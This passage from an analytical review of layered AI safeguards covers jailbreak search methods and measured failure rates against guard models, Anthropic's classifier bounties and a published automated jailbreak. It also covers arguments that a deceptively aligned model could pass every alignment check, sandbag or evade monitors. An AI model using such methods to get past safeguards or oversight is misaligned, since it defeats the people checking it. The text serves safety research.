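| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |

The rewriting attack used far fewer attempts than the genetic search and did worse against everything except the guard model. The genetic search surrounds the request with stock framing sentences that the guard model classifies as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack changes the request itself to read as harmless.

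Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the rewriting attacks failed against the guard model. But 78% failed with no safeguards, so the guard model made little measurable difference to this attack. The priming prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search, did best. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard model, since attacks on a guarded system could start from prompts already developed against the unguarded one. Even so, a developer who had tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard model and discarded the priming prompt.

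As with the genetic search, no pair of layers clearly exceeded the rewriting attack's baseline of 0.296. The conclusion about φ therefore held for both attacks, although the measured strength of the individual layers changed.

### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Some developers check each action before it runs. Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* measures how often five layers of such checks fail on the same actions, using 1,119 labeled actions and no adaptive attacker. One layer is a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in the text of a command. The other four are language models acting as judges, three of them versions of Claude and one recorded as GPT-5.5. A layer misses when it allows one of the 560 actions it should have blocked.

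Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Two independent layers score 2, and two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together score 1.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | n_mult |
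|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.1 |

For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. Their φ is about 0.43. For the rules and a judge, the geometric mean is 11.9%, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) is about 2.1, close to the 2 that independence would give.

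Adding judges helps only a little. When Yang counts an action as caught only if a judge blocks it outright, all four judges together score 1.65, so they are worth less than two independent judges. Using a different vendor didn't help much either. A DeepSeek judge scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with each of the others, about the same as two Claude models together.

Like φ, the score can be misleading when the layers have different miss rates. If one layer misses 2% of cases and a second misses 20%, including all of that 2%, the second layer catches nothing that the first misses, yet the pair scores 1.4. Yang therefore reports each score next to the lowest value possible at those miss rates.

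The results also depend on whether a judge's "review" verdict, which passes the decision to a person, counts as a catch. The GPT-5.5 judge returned this verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate across all 560 was 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, each time in favor of the judge that deferred most. Counting review as a catch makes sense only if someone is available to review the action.

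Yang could not determine how much of the correlation between judges comes from shared difficulty. Estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the scoring and on which other layers were used to measure difficulty.

The encouraging result for rules also calls for caution because Yang wrote the rule system and compiled the datasets, and for one dataset the project had added rules when a case exposed a gap. On the dataset that the rules were least prepared for, they missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang detected no correlation, but a formal test with limits set in advance failed to establish independence. On actions collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' failures and the judges' was about midway between independence and complete overlap. It was still smaller than the overlap among the judges.

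Improving one layer may not improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every group of three judges had already caught the actions that the new rules caught, so the stack caught no more than before.

Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack, and cites the original version of Alotaibi and colleagues' study in support. In the revision, Alotaibi and Ahmed still recommend testing the assembled stack, but they now say their correlations are too imprecise to show which layers would duplicate each other.

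### Language models share mistakes

Yang's judges were all general-purpose language models, and many guard models are language models too. Evidence from other tasks suggests that such models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

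Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Some matches were hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

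These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, whereas φ measures how strongly their failures are correlated. Two safeguards that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always agree when both are wrong, because each case has only one wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which could produce agreement even between models that aren't otherwise similar. Their results are a reason to doubt that judges from different vendors are independent, but they don't show what φ is for any particular pair.

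Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so a similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though only models from different developers were compared. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend, whereas difficulty explained most of the correlation in the Vicuna experiment. The tasks and measures are too different to tell which result would hold for guard models in general.

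Similarity affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a Qwen model, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Across the nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges mark a wrong answer as right when they share the other model's mistake.

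Goel and colleagues also give an example about safeguards. Researchers had proposed *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training. Later work found that the two affected the model's behavior similarly, so combining them may add less than their different aims suggest.

Shared mistakes hurt a majority vote more than a stack in which any layer can block. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. If each model were a layer and any correct one could block a harmful case, the joint miss rate would be 1.6%, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone, but the developer would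 also have to accept every false alarm from all 15.

### Why these measurements don't limit an attacker

A φ or n_mult value describes the cases in the test, and an attacker can change those cases. In Yang's experiment, for example, the rule layer's failures look almost independent of the judges' partly because the layer matches fixed patterns in a command, regardless of what the command means. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

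Suppose an attacker does this every time and the judge still misses 10.5% of the rewritten actions. The joint miss rate rises from 1.3% to 10.5%, about eight times as high. But n_mult stays at about 2, because the formula now compares 10.5% with the geometric mean of 100% and 10.5%:

ln(0.105) / ln(√(1 × 0.105)) = 2

The score still has the value expected of two independent layers when one of them has stopped working. φ cannot be used to detect this failure either, because it is undefined for a layer that misses everything. The real outcome could be worse than 10.5%, since the attacker can also choose wording that misleads the judge.

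A high correlation between two layers' failures on a fixed test also doesn't show what an attacker can do, because it doesn't measure how many attempts it takes to find a case that both layers miss.

Tests on fixed cases are still useful for finding layers that never block anything, or upgrades that catch only what other layers already catch. To learn how a stack holds up against deliberate attack, a developer has to attack the assembled stack. The resulting success rate is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve, as the staged attack in *STACK* showed. On Llama 2, the genetic search never beat Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack in 300 attempts. They report this as a failure to find an attack within their search budget and don't claim that the stack's true miss rate is zero. That stack also refused every harmless request they sent it.

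## Evidence from deployed misuse safeguards

A company that offers a model online has defenses that a laboratory stack lacks. It can log every query, compare requests from different users, limit how fast an account sends them, ban accounts that keep triggering the classifiers, and retrain a layer after someone gets past it. It also has to keep refusals rare enough that people keep using the product. Anthropic has published the most detail about such a stack, which screens its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

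### Two classifiers and a bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers: an input classifier, Claude's own refusal training, and an output classifier that scores the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. Both classifiers are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution". Anthropic can therefore cover a new threat by changing the list. In an example of what Littlewood and Strigini would call tailored diversity, the designers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would hide the answer from the output classifier.

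To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain. It invited 405 people, told them how the system was built and gave them ten questions. About 183 actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

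One reported universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The output classifier worked correctly, but the surrounding system could still send participants up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for Anthropic to deploy it. A retuned version, built on a smaller model and aimed at chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and needed 23.7% more computing power. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers, but these attempts were prepared in advance and did not adapt to the system. In February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours on a week-long public test of one version. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that four participants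 got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and that one of their attacks was a fully universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty while adding one layer at a time:

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

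On these prompts, the output classifier caught three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the other two layers. How much credit the input classifier gets depends on the order of the layers, because the output classifier might have caught many of the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues report no figure for the output classifier without the input classifier, so nobody can compute φ for the two. Participants had also written these prompts for a system with both classifiers, often toning the question down, which probably explains why even a model with no safeguards seldom gave a harmful answer.

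Sharma and colleagues also assume independence in what they call an illustrative model of how much the safeguards help. Making a weapon takes many steps, and they assume that at each step an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers were good enough, the attacker would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak would violate the independence assumption because it would unlock all ten steps together.

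### When each classifier sees half the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found as it continued to attack its own system. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material. An attacker could also get a harmful answer past the output classifier by having Claude use substitutions or metaphors that were hard to understand without the question. Combining the two techniques defeated both classifiers, because neither had access to the whole exchange.

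Such disguises also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. One attack of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. A layer is most useful when it forces this kind of conflict between evading the safeguard and getting accurate answers. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

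Anthropic responded by replacing the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the question. Later versions used less compute because a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a probe of Claude's internal activity does the screening. Paid testers attacked all four designs. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

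| Design | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

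The drop in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few discoveries. If the first and last designs were equally weak and each discovery were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounty and the questions partway through. Still, removing a layer did no visible harm, since one classifier that checked everything appears to have done at least as well as two that each checked half.

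The final design also differs from the stacks in the earlier experiments, where every layer gets a chance to block. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then refuses an exchange if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier, so the classifier cannot catch what the probe misses. It mainly clears false alarms, which lets Anthropic set the probe to flag about a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

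Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. These results support choosing layers that work in different ways, but they come from past attacks, and the team chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges it used for scoring.

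Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody in the bounty for the previous design had found one either. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the previous design, with considerable effort and automated tools. When a bounty turns up no such jailbreak, it shows how much effort was not enough for those participants with the tools they had.

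### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead measures the effort a successful attack takes, by recording how long its red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the older one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the newer one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

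These figures concern two systems and one team, so they don't establish a rate of progress. Protection was also very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies (2025) reports that breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the classifiers around it, and the developer has no accounts to ban.

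More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute points out that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that its monitor cannot.

The seven-hour figure doesn't contradict the thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties, because the bounty totals add up the time of many people, most of whom failed, while the institute reports how long its specialists took to succeed. Government testers sometimes also have help, such as the direct access Anthropic gave them to its classifiers' scores, which ordinary users never see. The institute doesn't say whether its seven-hour test involved such access.

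The hours also don't show which layer slowed the experts down. The institute credits the improvement to refusal training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, all of which companies introduced over the same period. To separate their effects, someone would have to repeat the expert attack with a different layer removed each time.

### Attacks on the commercial services

The staged attack in *STACK* depended on knowing which layer had blocked a request, and McKenzie and colleagues checked whether commercial services revealed this. Claude Opus 4's programming interface revealed it directly. GPT-5 didn't, but an attacker could infer it from clues across successive queries. The researchers also attacked the layers of each system separately and found weaknesses in both systems' layers.

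They take this as confirmation that their approach works on commercial systems, which somewhat overstates the evidence. Their main results don't include a success rate for a combined attack on either complete stack, and in their laboratory tests, parts that worked separately often did worse together. Both companies may also have changed what their services reveal since these 2025 models came out.

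Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute came closer to an end-to-end test in November 2025. They built an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each query, and ran it against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding GPT-5. They targeted the models' own refusals with simple jailbreaks that people had already found. They then graded the answers to biological misuse questions by the share of specific technical details each contained.

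| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score after the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with follow-up prompting | 75.6% |
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |

The averages leave out empty answers. The attack also worked on questions that weren't used to develop it, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The only feedback the attack needed from Claude was a refusal, so making every refusal look alike would probably not have stopped it.

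The few hundred dollars don't cover most of the work involved. Davies and colleagues spent months on the research. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, says that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The test took place a few days before Anthropic began its December trial of the probe-based design on real traffic, so it doesn't show how that design would have fared.

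Most importantly, the attack ran from accounts that were exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues say that so many blocked queries would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. Their test therefore measured the classifiers and the models, but not the defense of monitoring users and banning attackers.

### Making the search expensive

Classifiers evaluate one exchange at a time. Rate limits, bans and comparisons across many requests make it harder to search for a jailbreak, even when no single query looks suspicious. Davies and colleagues doubt that any defense limited to single interactions could fully prevent their attack. They recommend *batch-level monitoring*, which checks for suspicious patterns across traffic.

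As a rough calculation, suppose half of the 660,000 queries trigger a classifier and the provider bans an account after 20 flags. The attacker then needs 16,500 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would cost 50 times as much as the queries. If the provider bans accounts only after 1,000 flags, the attacker needs 330. A government could manage either number, and a criminal group might manage 330.

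The lower limit of 20 flags would ban large customers, because a business that sends a million harmless queries would trigger about 500 flags at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The provider would do better to track the share of an account's queries that trigger flags, and to link accounts that behave alike. Linking should be easier because an automated search sends thousands of similar queries in a short time. How well this works in practice isn't public. The institute says both companies have developed countermeasures to this particular attack, but gives no results for them.

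Human attackers are harder to detect by query volume than automated ones. In the test of Anthropic's final design, participants made about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, the 30 hours spent finding the one high-risk vulnerability would have involved roughly 3,400 attempts, about 0.5% of the number the automated attack used. The vulnerability fell short of a universal jailbreak, but monitoring that catches only enormous bursts of queries would have missed the search for it.

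An attacker can also search for jailbreaks on a substitute stack. In *STACK*, an attack developed this way sent the real target so few queries that it might never have triggered a ban. The provider then depends on its private classifiers being different from anything the attacker can obtain. This seems to have worked so far. Davies and colleagues know of no transfer attack that has produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against either company's system. The target in *STACK* was built from public models, so it isn't clear how much of the attack's success would carry over to a commercial stack.

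Penalties for searching for jailbreaks also affect only the person who searches. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can each use it with a few queries until the provider notices and repairs the defenses.

### Repairs, and breaches nobody reports

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one repair in detail. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. To leave a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, it set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. Researchers at Amazon still found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users until July 1.

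Anthropic has since trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but which also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic considers the original breach minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It also says US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

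The 99% figure is the share of attempts blocked for a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who looks for a variation. The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar point about its automated attack, which is a general method for producing jailbreaks and can still produce others after one is blocked. Patching helps if each new jailbreak takes longer to find than the last. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours suggests that this can happen in the area where companies have tried hardest, but there is much less evidence of it in other areas.

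A provider can patch only the breaches it learns about. The journalist Kovacs reports a disputed claim that a researcher jailbroke Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

This is better evidence than a company's silence, since few outsiders could search those logs. But it depends on the reviewers recognizing breaches. If they rely on the classifiers to pick out suspicious conversations, the review will also miss any attack that evaded the classifiers, and blocking and review will have failed from a common cause. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as a separate safeguard alongside its classifiers, but it has not published how often the two miss the same conversations.

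The number of published breaches is a lower limit on the true number, because someone who wanted a weapon would not have reported a breach. Nearly all of the breaches described here came from bounty participants, government testers or researchers at other companies, who had reasons to report what they found.

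## The argument that a misaligned model could defeat several alignment checks at once

Misuse safeguards defend against an attacker outside the system, and the model's own refusals are one of the layers. Alignment checks, however, have to work when the model itself may be the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, makes the same distinction by treating the user as the adversary in cases of misuse and the AI as the adversary in cases of misalignment. A developer can test how a model behaves, question it, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and examine its internal activity. Some researchers worry that a capable misaligned model could pass all of these checks for a single reason.

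### From an unintended goal to a clean record

The argument has four steps:

1. Training gives the model a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. The model can tell when a developer is checking it, or might be.
3. The model understands what the checks look for.
4. It behaves in whatever way passes them all, and pursues its goal only where it expects no check to catch it.

A "goal" here is an outcome that the model's behavior tends to produce across many situations, so the argument doesn't depend on whether models have feelings. Researchers call a model that fits all four steps *deceptively aligned*. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that such a model would, by hypothesis, pass any behavioral test, so a developer could catch it only by looking at the reasoning or internal activity that drives its choices.

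Some evidence supports the second and third steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote during an evaluation, in which it considered whether it was in "a test scenario". The report also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, told 80,000 Hours that models know their written reasoning is probably being monitored. Developers also publish many of their methods, so later models can learn about them.

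A misaligned model may pass alignment checks more easily than a jailbreaker gets past safeguards. A jailbreaker has to get something harmful through every layer, while a model under test doesn't need to do anything harmful yet and can just act as an aligned model would. This policy works for a behavioral test, an interview and a review of the model's past work, so the model doesn't have to optimize against all the checks jointly or find a separate solution for each.

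If a misaligned model can defeat several alignment checks at once, the developer learns very little from seeing it pass more of them. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that high evaluation scores are consistent with both aligned and deceptively aligned models. Suppose a developer initially sees a 5% chance that a model is deceptively aligned, and the model then passes four checks that an aligned model would always pass. If a deceptive model had an independent 10% chance of passing each check, the developer's estimate should fall to about 0.0005%. If a deceptive model would always pass all four, the estimate should stay at 5%.

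The argument shows what follows if a model satisfies all four steps, but not how likely any model is to do so. A model might also satisfy a step only partly, for example by recognizing crude tests but not realistic ones. If it can't tell when someone is watching, it has to behave well nearly all the time, which is most of what the developer wanted from it. The danger is then mostly in the few situations where the model is confident that nobody is checking, or where misbehaving successfully would leave the developer unable to correct it.

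The argument is also weaker for checks on internal activity. Even if a model has learned that a probe monitors its activity, it may be unable to change what the probe measures.

### Two routes that need no plan

Training can produce a model that passes every check even if the model has no goal of passing them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes Mallen and Shlegeris's "behavioral selection model", in which optimization favors whatever passes the selection criteria. A model that behaves well only when monitored meets those criteria just as fully as one that always behaves well.

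The effect can build up over repeated rounds of testing. Suppose a developer finds a bad tendency and retrains the model until it passes all the checks. Each round has a 20% chance of removing the tendency, a 5% chance of hiding it from every check, and a 75% chance of changing nothing. The process ends with a hidden tendency 20% of the time (0.05 / 0.25), although a single round hides it only 5% of the time. The final risk depends on how often retraining hides the tendency compared with how often it removes it.

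The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports early signs of this. Tests designed to reduce oversight-evading behavior have not eliminated it, and penalizing the behavior can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring instead of doing what developers intended. Shah and colleagues say developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal for this reason. A check kept out of training has not shaped the model, so it can still catch what the other checks missed. But if the developer retrains the model after each failure until it passes, the check becomes another selection criterion.

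The other unplanned route is that the overseers share the model's blind spots. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that a certain insecure way of storing passwords is safe, and it writes code that uses this method. A second model reviews the code, a third writes tests for it and a fourth monitors the finished work. If all of them learned the same mistake, the flaw passes every check although no model tried to hide it. This is a realistic risk because language models share many errors, even across companies. People can share blind spots too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and a bias that shaped the model's training will not stand out to evaluators who share it.

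These routes need different remedies. Making tests harder to recognize helps against a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, but not against a flaw that none of the existing overseers can see. A different kind of overseer may notice that flaw, but a deceptive model might satisfy both new and existing overseers.

### Four checks with one shared cause

All three routes are examples of a common cause, one condition that makes several layers fail together. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply.

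Suppose four checks each miss 10% of cases. If they fail independently, all four miss the same case 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that 2% of cases trigger a condition that defeats all four, and that the checks fail independently in the other 98%. To keep each check's overall miss rate at 10%, its miss rate in those other cases, m, must satisfy:

0.02 + 0.98 · m = 0.10, so m ≈ 8.2%

joint miss rate = 0.02 + 0.98 · m⁴ ≈ 2.004%

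The joint miss rate is about 200 times what independence would give, though no single check looks any worse than before. Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.000% |

The failure correlation φ between any two of these checks is only about 0.18, so a developer who looked at pairs might conclude that the checks are nearly independent.

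An additional check helps if it still works when the condition is present. A fifth check that misses 10% of cases but shares the weakness leaves the joint miss rate at 2%, while one that misses half of all cases, regardless of the condition, reduces it to 1%.

If a developer ran the four checks on 1,000 cases that included the condition at its usual rate, about 20 cases would pass all four, and the problem would be obvious. If the test set contained no such cases, each check would appear to miss 8.2% of cases, and their failures would look independent. A test set could easily omit deceptive alignment, because developers can label a model as deceptive only if they have already caught it or deliberately made it so.

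The meaning of the 2% also depends on what counts as a case. If the condition is a property of certain prompts, about one prompt in 50 gets past all the checks. Deceptive alignment would instead be a property of the model, so the 2% could mean that one model in 50 is deceptive. A company that deploys a single model would then face a 2% chance that its checks fail together whenever that model has reason to hide something. Running the same four checks on the same model many times doesn't reduce this risk.

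### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion holds only if their ten imaginary techniques fail independently. In the same paper, first released in October 2025, Dung and Mai ask which real techniques would fail under the same conditions, a question they believe nobody had examined systematically. They compare seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems:

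- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* has people rate a model's answers and trains the model toward the behavior they prefer.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)* uses another AI's ratings, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization* lets a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will do better than its supervisor.
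- *Debate* has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined result and repeats the process.

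They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and pick seven that could affect many techniques. One is a high *safety tax*, meaning that a technique costs so much money or performance that developers may not use it. Another is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In their table, which follows in plainer words, "fails" means that the condition can defeat the technique:

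| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | holds | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Deceptive alignment early in training | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |
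| AIs collude with each other | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Emergent misalignment | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly the same failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They rate Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the most promising in theory because they have the fewest failure modes, but both are expensive. Debate and representation engineering cost less, and they mostly fail under different conditions from each other.

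The table doesn't always match the text. According to the text, deception and collusion could undermine iterated amplification, but according to the table, they could not. The text also counts extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. Going by the text, iterated amplification has four failure modes and representation engineering has two, so iterated amplification no longer stands out. The discussion also implies that representation engineering is safe from dangerous generalization, although the table and the earlier analysis both contradict this.

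Dung and Mai make several recommendations:

- Researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.
- Publicly funded projects should consider pursuing Scientist AI, since private companies are unlikely to accept its cost.
- AI companies should study how to add debate to their existing training, with representation engineering as a further layer.
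- Researchers should work on how alignment training generalizes, because only Scientist AI escapes that failure mode.
- Governments should make developers more willing and able to pay for safety, and should shape how AI development proceeds.
- If the available techniques turn out to share most of their failure modes, companies should develop and deploy dangerous systems more cautiously.

They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, a developer could switch to a training method designed to prevent that.

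The case for combining debate with representation engineering is weaker than the table suggests. The table separately lists deceptive alignment, which can defeat representation engineering, and collusion, which can defeat debate, but one deceptive model might cause both. If the two debaters are copies of that model, they may have the same hidden goal and a reason to protect each other. The claim that debate exposes deception relies on proofs that honest strategies win under idealized conditions, and Dung and Mai say it is an open question whether debate works in practice. Their table shows no shared failure mode for representation engineering and Scientist AI, but they say substantial research is needed to learn whether Scientist AI can be combined with current methods.

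Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and say that neither list is exhaustive. An entry of "fails" could mean a 1% chance of failure or near certainty, and the table doesn't include the likelihood of each condition, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. The paper compares ways to make a model safe and leaves out tests and monitoring. It therefore supports the argument about alignment checks only indirectly, by identifying conditions such as deceptive alignment that could affect checks as well. Dung and Mai consider tests and monitoring promising additions to a stack because these methods differ so much from training techniques.

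### How far a misaligned model resembles a human attacker

The attacks on image classifiers and jailbreak safeguards show what people can do when they have many tries, learn from each one and can tell when they have succeeded. A misaligned model may lack all of these advantages. The automated attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5's safeguards relied on accounts exempt from bans, but a developer might withdraw a misaligned model after catching it once, and the model can't open a new account to try again.

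A model also gets less feedback than a jailbreaker, who can read the answer and see whether the attack worked. A model usually can't tell whether an auditor has become suspicious. It starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, unless the developer gives it some form of memory. In Jain and colleagues' small test, attackers who couldn't see their previous attempts never succeeded.

The developer also has much more control over the model than over a person. A model cannot choose its own weights or training history. Its developer can copy it, put thousands of copies through the same situation, restore an earlier version and read its internal activity. This gives the defender white-box access to the attacker, the reverse of the image experiments, in which the attackers had white-box access to the defense. However, people still understand little of what they see inside a model.

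However, the model may know the checks better than most outsiders do. It may have learned about them from published research, and a model that writes code inside an AI company may work on the monitors. It may also need to succeed only once, whereas a jailbreaker who gets one answer past a stack of defenses still needs other answers to make a weapon. If a model copied its weights to a computer outside the company, or weakened the checks on its successor, later checks might not undo the damage.

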